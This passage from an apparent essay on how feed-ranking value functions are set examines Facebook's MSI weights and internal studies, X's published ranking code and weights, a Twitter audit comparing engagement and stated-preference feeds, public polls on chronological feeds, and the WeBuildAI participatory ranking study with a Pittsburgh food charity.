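In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, over passive reading and watching. He gave people's well-being as the reason. Drawing on leaked documents, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2021 that the company also wanted to reverse a 2017 decline in comments, likes and reshares. Both reasons may have been sincere, and no document can show how much each counted.

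According to Hagey and Horwitz's account of the documents, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment or reshare 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how close the two people were. Before multipliers, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while one with 10 likes and 10 long comments earned 310, whether the comments were friendly or hostile.

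Facebook's own researchers warned that they had found publishers and political parties turning to outrage because it now spread further. Some European parties told the company that they had made their posts more negative as a result. Clementson argues that research on feeds has neglected this change in the supply of content. The evidence for it is mostly what publishers and parties said, and they had an interest in blaming the algorithm. But a holdout group of users could not have tested for the change, so complaints were about the best evidence available.

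Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 internal study in which items with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be rated low quality by Facebook's own scoring system. In a 2020 internal analysis of survey answers, the posts that reached the most people were less often rated "good for the world" than average, and more often "bad for the world".

Such correlations are easy to misread. A feed that ranks by both engagement and quality will show a poor post only if its predicted engagement is very high. Among the posts people see, low quality will therefore tend to go with high engagement, even if the two are unrelated across all the posts the feed could show. Participants at the workshop knew of this problem and still thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict between engagement and quality, particularly for posts about politics and health.

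Facebook also tested whether MSI had achieved its stated purpose. In a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. This is a poor result for a change that Facebook justified by well-being, but it doesn't prove that the change failed. Even large ranking changes seldom move such broad measures by more than a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the survey could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

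The company later reversed parts of the change. In 2020, according to Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus in *The Washington Post*, Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists had found that posts which drew angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. Hagey and Horwitz describe another proposal, to stop boosting posts for being likely to set off long chains of resharing. Facebook had already done this for civic and health content. An internal note recorded that Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it if that would materially reduce MSI, the measure Facebook had adopted as a stand-in for people's well-being.

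In 2021 Facebook went further for civic content, its term for posts about politics and social issues. It stopped giving any weight to predictions that someone would comment on or share such a post, though other factors could still raise the post's ranking. The change amounts to a second value function for one subject, and two other platforms at the workshop said that they too ranked civic and health content differently. Ranking civic content separately requires someone to decide what counts as civic, and a post about vaccines or school meals could be classified either way. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed direction again and announced that it would treat civic content from accounts people follow much more like everything else.

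Facebook had milder options. In a 15-day test in 2020, it ranked political content partly by whether people would say a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it added to the ranking a prediction of "lightweight" negative feedback, such as tapping the X in a post's corner. Survey answers of "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. Facebook chose these outcomes and produced the figures itself, and the 2020 test was far too short to reveal a delayed effect like the one found in the quality holdout.

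### What practitioners told one another

Eighteen people attended the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper. They represented seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, and former employees of an eighth platform also took part. The organisers drafted 20 propositions about ranking beforehand, which the group discussed and refined for eight hours. The paper sets out the public evidence for each one.

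Five of the seven platforms used item-level surveys. One reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. Several had found that a single model works better for some kinds of content than for others (cats versus politics, for example), so a platform may need to collect extra answers on the subjects it predicts worst. Several also said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for that.

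The paper describes how platforms try out survey wordings to find one whose answers match the quality measures they already have. A company can in this way find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. If so, users' answers were genuine, but the company had decided beforehand which answers it wanted to act on. A company may therefore be telling the truth when it says it demotes posts because users dislike them, even if it chose the goal itself.

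Some participants often saw a ranking change affect countries, age groups or heavy users very differently, while others thought large differences were rare. Such differences matter because an average change of 1% could be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. YouTube researchers have described adjusting the site's recommender for the 5% of users who watched the most "unhealthy" content, rather than for the average viewer.

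The platforms' accounts at the workshop were anonymous, so nobody can check which platform reported the 0.2 or whether it was typical. Several of the paper's authors worked at LinkedIn or Pinterest, and people who volunteer to spend a day discussing alternatives to engagement probably favour them more than their colleagues do. But much of what the participants reported was unflattering to their own methods, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible.

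### X publishes its code

X has gone further than any of these companies in publishing its formula. Its owner, Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X, also intervenes in the ranking personally. In February 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter *Platformer* that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. Their sources were employees and internal documents.

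The first code release followed that March. Bekavac and Mayer cite a reading of its documentation in which one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author then engaged with it. The code also multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" accounts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. A higher score only helps a post if it lifts the post above its competitors in somebody's feed, so doubling the score doesn't double the audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* also cautioned that platforms change their weights often. X had already revised the published file once by the time the article appeared.

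*What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, recounts that soon after the release, X removed code that counted how often people saw posts from particular groups of users. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones. But counting how often posts are seen doesn't promote them, and engineers could have used the counts to favour those groups, to check that a change hadn't harmed them, or to keep the owner informed. The *Platformer* report is stronger evidence of favouritism because it describes an intervention, not just a measurement.

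The 2025 release removed or disconnected the explicit boosts for paying accounts. Bekavac and Mayer found that a user's paid status is still an input to the model that predicts engagement, though the code doesn't show its effect. They also found 30 ranking weights, all with a default of 0.0, so the code as published would give every post a score of zero. The release still contained code that no longer runs, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who didn't check which parts were live could easily have reported those filters as current policy.

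That release also added Grok, the language model made by Musk's AI company xAI. When X switches the feature on, Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, and filters can remove posts it marks as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The code doesn't define "slop" or "low quality", so those labels depend on Grok's judgment, and the rest of the system receives only the result. Another annotation labels a post's politics as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes it as only for tracking, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. However, the code can log how many posts with each political label a given viewer saw, which is a more detailed version of the kind of count X deleted in 2023.

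PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that in January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's algorithm within a week and then every four weeks. The code released on 20 January ranked posts with a model built on Grok's architecture. It still added up weighted predictions, as Li and Gao note, so the language-model technology had changed the predictions but not the form of the value function. In July Musk promised to publish the whole codebase, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed out that his earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

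X's release of 13 August 2026 was much fuller and included the weights in use, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Some readers concluded that one report, at −234 points, cancelled out 468 likes at 0.5 points each. X added a note the next day explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a report were exactly a thousandth as likely as a like, the report term would subtract 0.234 points for every 0.5 points the like term added.

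X has continued to adjust the weights. The latest account is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which a user, Mick, interprets a release from after 24 November with help from the AI model Claude. Mick points out that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" has risen in steps since August. But the like weight has also risen, and only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts.

| Predicted action | Weight in August (Antipov) | Worth in likes | Latest weight (Mick) | Worth in likes |
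|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.708 | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 40 | 20 | 28.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 | −55.72 | −78.7 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −117.6 | −58.8 | −83.1 |
| Report | −234 | −468 | −234 | −330.5 |

If the like weight is correct in both accounts, it now takes fewer likes to offset a "not interested" than it did in August, even though the weight of "not interested" has risen by 29%. Penalties whose weights did not change are now about 30% weaker relative to a like. A reader who saw only the 29% rise would wrongly conclude that the "not interested" penalty had become stronger, at least for posts that compete mainly on likes.

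Other parts of the August code serve creators. One mechanism lifts fresh posts from small accounts to around 15th or 16th place in some feeds so that more people see them. In August it covered accounts with up to 1,000 followers, though some of the settings varied between experimental groups. Mick says the limit is 50,000 in the latest release, and that X now tries these posts only on people who read the language they are written in.

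The newest use of Grok, which bears directly on the formula, is to label posts that seem written to draw replies, shares or clicks. Mick quotes X's description of the reply label: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post". At the August weight of 5, a post with a 2% chance of a reply would lose 0.10 points, as much as a 20% chance of a like added. This is a sensible response to creators who end every post with a question, and it makes the value function depend on a language model's assessment of an author's intentions. The final switch isn't in the public code, so Mick could only infer that the rule is live.

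Keith Coleman, X's head of product, has said the company wants outsiders to audit and criticise the code, and wants a system people like and trust, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Coleman also said X's engineers would consider changes the public submits. X still decides which to accept. In October, Musk announced two changes to the ranking, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

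X's published weights are the most direct evidence that any large platform has given of its objectives. They show that X values a copied link at 20 points, but not how it chose 20 or what happened to users when it tried 10. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Facebook's leaked documents contain plenty of argument and test results, but only scattered pieces of the formula.

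### Editors who score the stories

Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, says its editors grade each news story on its news value and on how well it serves the broadcaster's public mission, for instance by reporting from the scene or letting the people affected speak. Software then orders the stories in the broadcaster's app by these grades and each story's age. A story that few people would click on can lead the list because an editor thinks the public ought to know about it.

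In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the grade is a quality metric, the same for every listener. Facebook and YouTube also have quality metrics, but they use them to correct a ranking built on predicted behaviour, whereas here the ranking starts from the editors' judgment. The editors' grade is also easier to challenge. A listener who thinks a story deserved a higher grade can complain to an editor who knows why it got the one it did, while nobody at X could give a comparable explanation of a single post's score.

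Grading by editors is practical only when there are few items. A newsroom can grade everything it publishes in a day, but X collects about 1,700 candidate posts each time somebody opens the feed. Editors also grade their own organisation's work and may favour what journalists admire over what listeners need. Developers still have to decide how quickly a high grade should lose weight as a story ages, which can matter as much as the grade.

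The BBC carried out a large user research project to find out from its audience which values its services should reflect, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* used the results as one of the four sources for its list of values. The BBC could learn from this research which values its audience cares about, but an editor or engineer would still have to decide how many points a story should earn for serving one of them.

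## What surveys and audits show about what users want

Platforms keep most of their user surveys private, so outsiders who want to know what people think of a feed have to collect their own data. They can poll the public about feeds in general, or audit a platform by recording what the live system shows real people and comparing it with a baseline. One team combined the two approaches on Twitter.

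### Twitter's ranking, tweet by tweet

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked feed, while the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two feeds shuffled together. They could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

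Earlier studies had found that emotional and hostile tweets get more engagement, but they couldn't rule out that users had chosen to follow emotional, hostile people. Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological baseline shows what the ranking adds to a user's own choice of accounts.

The ranked tweets were more partisan than the chronological ones, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the opposing political side, also by 0.24. Their authors seemed angrier, by 0.47, and readers felt worse about the other side after seeing them, by 0.17.

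A standard deviation here reflects how much users' chronological feeds differ from one another, so the raw numbers are easier to picture. About 8.5% of tweets in the chronological feeds expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 11.6% in the ranked feeds. Feelings about the other side changed by an average of only about 0.04 points per tweet on a scale from −2 to 2, which is tiny, though people read a lot of tweets.

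Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey with the ranked feed. Anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations, happiness and anxiety by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. This contradicted one of the team's predictions, that readers would feel happier and less angry. They had reasoned that platforms test their rankings for retention and that people presumably return to what cheers them up.

For each tweet, users also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated tweets in the ranked feeds slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feeds, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated *political* tweets in the ranked feeds lower, by 0.18. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, political tweets averaged 0.52 in the chronological feeds and 0.47 in the ranked ones, so "yes" answers far outnumbered "no" answers in both. Users slightly preferred the political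 tweets that the algorithm displaced to the ones it picked. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the ranked feed, but these answers suggest that the extra time overstates how much more they like it.

### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that follows stated preferences. From the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten with the highest scores for "do you want to see tweets like this", breaking ties at random. In a variant, they broke ties by ranking hostile tweets lower. The table gives each feed's difference from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

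| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility towards the opposing side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reader wants such tweets | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

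The last row is unsurprising because the researchers selected tweets that users had said they wanted. The other rows are more informative, showing that with the simple stated-preference feed, anger, partisanship and hostility fell most of the way back to their levels in the chronological feed, and readers were considerably happier.

The reduction in hostility was one-sided. The simple version of the stated-preference feed showed fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side than the engagement feed did, but almost as many attacks on the opponents. Such attacks made up 33% of its political tweets, compared with 34% in the engagement feed. Readers' feelings about the other side afterwards did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by stated preference could show people more of what they already agree with.

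The variant takes half a point off any hostile tweet. Since the possible answers are a whole point apart, a hostile tweet the user wants (1 − 0.5 = 0.5) still ranks above a calm one the user is indifferent to (0). The penalty matters only when the user gave two tweets the same answer, which is very common with only three possible answers. Suppose someone says "yes" to 14 tweets, 6 of them hostile. The top ten will contain only tweets the user wants, however ties are broken, but breaking them at random includes about four hostile tweets. The penalty puts the 8 calm tweets first, which leaves room for only 2 hostile ones.

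In the audit data, this variant cut the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents from 33% to 17% without lowering users' stated preference for the tweets they were shown. This suggests that a platform may not have to choose between pleasing users and calming them down. But users' answers gave no reason to make the change, so somebody had to decide that hostility was bad and set the penalty at half a point. A penalty of 1.5 points would have overruled users by ranking hostile tweets they wanted below calm ones they didn't care about.

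Both simulated feeds drew on a very small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. A real platform has far more candidates. It might therefore do better than this simulation, or it might find material that flatters each side even more.

### Twitter then and X now

The audit describes one service at one point in time. Twitter has since become X, and the company has replaced its ranking model and changed its weights several times, so the 0.24 may no longer hold.

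The participants weren't typical either. They were crowd workers who used Twitter at least a few times a week and were willing to install an extension. More than half were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with a third and 43% of frequent Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. The party imbalance is less worrying because most of the political effects held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately. Results were also similar when the analysis used labels from the language model GPT-4 instead of the readers' judgments of the tweets.

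The chronological feed used as the baseline also reflects some of the ranking's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors learn to write what it ranks highly. The comparison would therefore understate the ranking's total effect.

The later study of X that Stanford HAI summarised compared two feeds, but it asked users about their general values rather than about each post. In Britain the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, asked 1,000 people to classify the top four posts in the feed they used most, on Instagram, Facebook, X, Bluesky or TikTok. Only 18% of the posts came from someone they knew, according to a news report on Newswav. That figure describes what people see but doesn't show whether they want it, since someone who opens TikTok for comedy may be content to see no posts from friends. The Twitter audit was valuable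 because it compared the feed with a baseline and asked users whether they wanted each post, and neither later study did both.

### Polls on chronological feeds

Pollsters usually ask about feeds in the abstract, and more people usually choose chronological order than algorithmic ranking. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026), 46% of Americans preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one, though the heaviest users leaned toward the algorithm. YouGov also asked about this choice in a January 2025 poll of 1,156 adults and in *Social Media Preferences* (2023), a poll of 1,000 people.

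| | Prefer chronological | Prefer algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, March 2023 | 53% | 22% |
| All adults, January 2025 | 51% | 24% |
| Under 30, January 2025 | 30% | 51% |
| 30 and over, January 2025 | 57% | 16% |
| All adults, 2026 | 46% | 26% |
| Heaviest users, 2026 | 38% | 44% |

The chronological lead seems to be shrinking, although the change from 2023 to 2025 is well within the margin of error.

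Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian article about the latest YouGov poll, suggests that heavy users differ from other users because they adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. It's also possible that people who like ranked feeds spend more time on them, or that heavy users are simply younger. The 2025 poll allows a rough check on age. In that poll, 43% of under-30s spent at least five hours a day on social media, compared with 13% of older adults, so about half of these heavy users were under 30. If age alone determined preferences, roughly 44% of them would choose chronological order and 33% an algorithm. The 2026 result is close to the reverse, so age probably isn't the whole explanation, though the two polls may define heavy use differently. Neither poll can show whether heavy users learned to like the algorithm or liked it from the start. Finding out would require following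 the same people over time.

The polls also seem to contradict the Twitter audit, whose participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones. The results differ partly because the audit covered only regular users of one platform, most of them young. They also differ because YouGov asked people to choose a principle for ordering posts, while Milli and colleagues asked about the posts themselves. Someone can enjoy most of what an algorithm picks and still dislike the idea of a company doing the picking, so a platform can't fairly use one kind of answer to dismiss the other.

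### Who people want in charge

None of these poll questions directly concerns who should set a feed's goals. YouGov came closest by offering a third option, a feed selected by an editorial team or an appointed user, which only 8% chose in 2023 and 4% in 2025. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to put editors in charge of social feeds, but they are weak evidence about a public broadcaster's app, where people expect editors to choose.

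Polls on power and regulation are less direct evidence of what users want from recommender systems. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much political power, which doesn't imply that they want the government to have more power. *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the summer of 2026 in which majorities of both parties supported more government rules for how these companies do business, including age checks. Change Research (2026), however, reported that Americans oppose government oversight of social media.

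The two results may not conflict. The polls were taken about a year and a half apart, and Change Research carried out its survey weeks before Meta ended its fact-checking programme in January 2025. The wording also differs. "Rules for how companies conduct business" brings to mind child safety and privacy, while "government oversight of social media" can sound like officials reading people's posts, so a person could reasonably want such rules and still fear government oversight. Neither phrase mentions ranking, so an advocate who cites either poll as a mandate for regulating feeds overstates what it shows.

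People may also want different things from their own feed and from feeds in general. In the January 2025 YouGov poll, 48% said that social media companies have a responsibility to expose users to diverse perspectives, and 27% said that they don't. A chronological feed doesn't provide that exposure if a person follows only people who agree with them.

### What makes a good measurement

Survey answers need to be good measures of the values they stand for if engineers are going to put them into a value function or regulators are going to judge platforms by them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* pairs each value on its list with example metrics, and reports that it was hard to write definitions more specific than "do good" but less specific than a particular number. A metric can be a poor measure of a value in several ways.

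A measure is valid if it tracks the value it is meant to represent, and the hostility measure in the Twitter audit shows how easily a measure can fall short of this. The question covered "anger, frustration, or hostility", so a frustrated tweet about a minister's broken promise would count alongside a vicious one. Because of a mistake in the answer options for quoted tweets, the researchers also had to merge every answer above "not at all" into a single "yes", so slight frustration counted as much as extreme hostility. The measure still seems good enough to compare the two feeds, since these flaws affected both in the same way, but it would be a much riskier basis for demoting individual posts.

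Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. Single answers are often unreliable because people are distracted, or in a different mood the next day, but averages can be much more reliable. If ratings of two tweets from the same feed correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* tweets is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). If *r* is 0.3, an average over ten tweets has a reliability of 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Unreliability also limits how well any model can predict the answers. If the reliability of a single answer is 0.5, even a perfect prediction of what each person thought would correlate at only √0.5, or about 0.71, with what they said. The platforms' survey predictions have a typical correlation of 0.2, and some of that weakness may be due to unreliable answers.

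A measure can pass both tests and still be unacceptable to the people it affects. Members of a group protesting against mistreatment might agree that their posts are angry, and that raters consistently say so, but deny that this kind of anger should count against them. Statistics cannot settle that complaint, and designers can learn of it only by asking the people whose posts the measure would demote, as well as the readers.

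### How answers go wrong

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. In March 2023, 48% of respondents told YouGov that it would be good for a platform to display posts using an algorithm that considers the user's interests and behaviour, the popularity of the content and the engagement it receives. But 66% of the same people approved of "personalized recommendations" based on interests and behaviour. The second question was about discovering new content, which accounts for some of the gap, but the word "algorithm" probably put people off too.

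The format of the question matters even more. Although 48% called the algorithmic display good, only 22% picked it when they had to choose one. When people rated chronological order alone, 76% approved of it, so at least 24% of respondents approved of both. From the same thousand people, a company could truthfully report that about half of Americans like algorithmic feeds, while a critic could report that only about a fifth would choose one. Forcing a choice also hides the people who would like both kinds of feed, which many platforms could easily offer.

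Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. People might exaggerate their interest in serious news, or deny enjoying a cruel joke. In the Twitter audit, this would make users seem less keen on hostile tweets than they are. Yet users accepted attacks on their opponents about as readily as the engagement algorithm showed them such attacks. Either the participants were fairly candid, or they did not find such attacks embarrassing.

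Survey results can also be skewed by who chooses to answer. Suppose that half of a platform's users are satisfied and that satisfied users are twice as likely to fill in the survey. Two-thirds of the answers will come from satisfied users, and sending out more surveys won't change that share. A survey of current users also misses people who hated the feed enough to leave. Pollsters correct for some of this by weighting responses, and in the 2023 YouGov poll a person could count for between 0.26 and 6.5 times as much as an average respondent. But pollsters can weight only by traits they know, such as age, education and past votes. If people who distrust algorithms also avoid online panels, weighting by age won't correct for their absence.

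The Twitter audit lost participants at several stages. People agreed to take part 2,504 times, but 439 of those attempts ended before the extension had collected the data, because people decided against it or it failed. After unfinished surveys and failed attention checks were excluded, 1,730 remained. People wary enough to refuse the extension might also have different views about ranking. The survey took about half an hour, so some participants may have grown careless by the twentieth tweet, despite the attention checks.

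### Is behaviour more honest?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still conclude that surveys aren't worth the trouble. You give up nothing by telling a researcher that you want calmer politics, but reading an angry thread takes ten minutes that you could have spent on something else. The sceptic therefore treats clicks as evidence of what people want, and survey answers as evidence only of who they would like to be. On this view, a platform that followed the survey would be serving preferences its users don't have.

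This objection has some merit, especially for the polls. Someone who prefers a chronological feed in principle may never have used one for a month and found out how much sorting it leaves to them. The objection is weaker for the Twitter audit, in which people judged tweets they had just read. If the participants had been describing their ideal selves, one would expect them to reject attacks on their opponents, or at least to ask for a wider range of views, but they did neither.

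Behaviour doesn't directly show what people want, either. People act on impulse, as Kleinberg and colleagues model, and Uğurel and Yabe suggest that they also keep to habits when better options exist and tend to settle for whatever is good enough when thinking takes effort. A click shows only that someone chose to open this item now, out of the few on the screen, and not whether they would have preferred a different selection.

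Ranking by stated preference instead of engagement can show people either more or less content from their own group. Agan and colleagues found in a study of Facebook that ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues, who contrast their results with that study, found the opposite for political groups. Perhaps many people regard a preference for their own race or religion as a bias they would rather not have, but a preference for their own party as a considered opinion. If so, asking people to reflect would reduce some kinds of division and entrench others.

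Taking the answers as sincere creates a different problem, because users on each side objected much more to attacks on themselves than to attacks on their opponents. A feed that followed each user's wishes separately would hide posts attacking that user's side but keep showing posts attacking the other side. The targets of those posts would have no say in whether other people saw them.

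## Studies in which stakeholders set the goals together

One way to give those people a say is for everyone affected by a ranking to set its goals together. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI*, over a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops, schools and caterers call the charity when they have surplus food. A dispatcher picks a shelter, food pantry or other non-profit to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there.

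On a busy day, one dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would suggest recipients and spread the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers. The staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance, so they were open to letting others help decide.

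The researchers recruited three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Of these 23 participants, 15 completed every session. The others left early because their jobs or schedules changed.

### Turning someone's priorities into a model

The models used eight factors, which the researchers took from earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders. The factors included travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood a recipient serves, and how many weeks had passed since the recipient last received a donation.

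Each participant chose which recipient should get a donation in each of 40 to 50 made-up pairs. Software then searched for weights that would explain the choices, assuming that a person values each recipient by a weighted sum of its factors plus normally distributed random variation.

Suppose someone's weights are −2 for travel time and 3 for poverty, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and a poverty rate of 0.3 has a value of −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 for this person. A distant pantry with a travel time of 0.6 and a poverty rate of 0.8 has a value of −1.2 + 2.4 = 1.2. If the random variation in each pantry's value has a standard deviation of 1, the person would choose the distant pantry about 69% of the time. The software adjusts the weights step by step to maximize the probability of the choices the person actually made. The result is a value function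 much like a feed's, except that it represents one person's priorities.

Participants could also write their own rules by giving points to each factor. To compare these rules with the learned models, Lee and colleagues had participants answer 50 new pairwise comparisons, showed them how well each model predicted their answers, and asked which model represented them better without saying which was which. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Among the 14 people with complete data, the learned models matched an average of 83% of the new answers and the written rules matched 78%. One man chose his rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow principles, and he distrusted his own case-by-case choices.

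The method also affected which priorities people expressed. One employee's written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices between pairs favoured short journeys because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. This resembles the gap between stated and revealed preferences, except that both of her answers were deliberate, so either would be hard to dismiss as an impulse. She chose the learned model because she considered it more practical.

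### Dividing the votes

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought a group's voting power should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the proposed shares of voting power and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
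|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One employee therefore had about eight times as much influence as one donor. Even the donors gave themselves the least power, or tied for the least, because they have no part in the process after handing over the food. Participants gave the staff the most because the staff know the whole operation. That may be sensible, but people who could have redistributed power gave nearly half of it to the organisation that already had it. The choice also mattered because staff models put much more weight on travel time and the last donation than on the other factors, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly.

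The software shows the dispatcher the top twelve recipients, with each one's score and average rank in each group, and the dispatcher picks one. Nearly all the participants liked having a person make the final choice.

### The algorithm against the dispatchers

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

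| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median neighbourhood poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Spreading donations evenly is easy; choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32. More impressively, the algorithm also sent food to poorer areas without lengthening the drives.

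The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or couldn't handle the type of food, but it otherwise assumed that the chosen recipient would accept the food. A real dispatcher may have called a small pantry first and got no answer. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare their algorithm with one that engineers had written alone using the same factors. The study therefore shows that people without programming experience can build a good ranking together, but not that their participation made it better than an expert's would have been.

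### How participants' attitudes changed

In interviews, all participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to see the charity more favourably, some because they had learned how hard its decisions were. One volunteer had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex choices, but trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how the models were made and how they performed.

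The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from the process that the volunteers' models varied widely. One employee reflected that "you end up hearing from the people who care". Employees also found that they had been following different rules, some favouring mid-sized recipients and others large ones.

One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She concluded that their principles differed from hers, but she still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to create it.

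These are the views of volunteers who stayed for several sessions, received $10 an hour and gave their opinions to the team that had built the system. One donor said he found the algorithm fair partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers, so a driver who had never met them might judge it differently.

### What the charity used later

The study ended before the charity used the algorithm for real donations. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a later tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Lee and is now in use at 412 Food Rescue and other charities. The tool screens out recipients that are closed or can't accept the food, then gives a higher rank to those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while.

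Food Rescue Hero credits the research with identifying these factors and says dispatchers' feedback led to improvements, but its account includes no votes by donors, recipients or volunteers. The ranking also leaves out food insecurity by neighbourhood because the data have geographical gaps, although everyone in the original study wanted to favour areas with more poverty and less access to food. The participants' work seems to have influenced the choice of factors without giving them lasting control of the ranking.

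In *people over algorithms putting human expertise at the heart of smart tech*, Ridge reports that the number of rescues going to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest has doubled since the tool's launch. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and gives no comparison group. Some of those sites would probably have recovered from a slow period anyway, and growth in total donations could also have raised the number.

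### Agreeing on values before weights

The charity's stakeholders already shared a mission, whereas people discussing recommenders in general must first agree on which values matter. The workshop behind *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* aimed to reach that agreement. Its roughly 40 participants, nearly all US-based, came through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of about 100 organisations.

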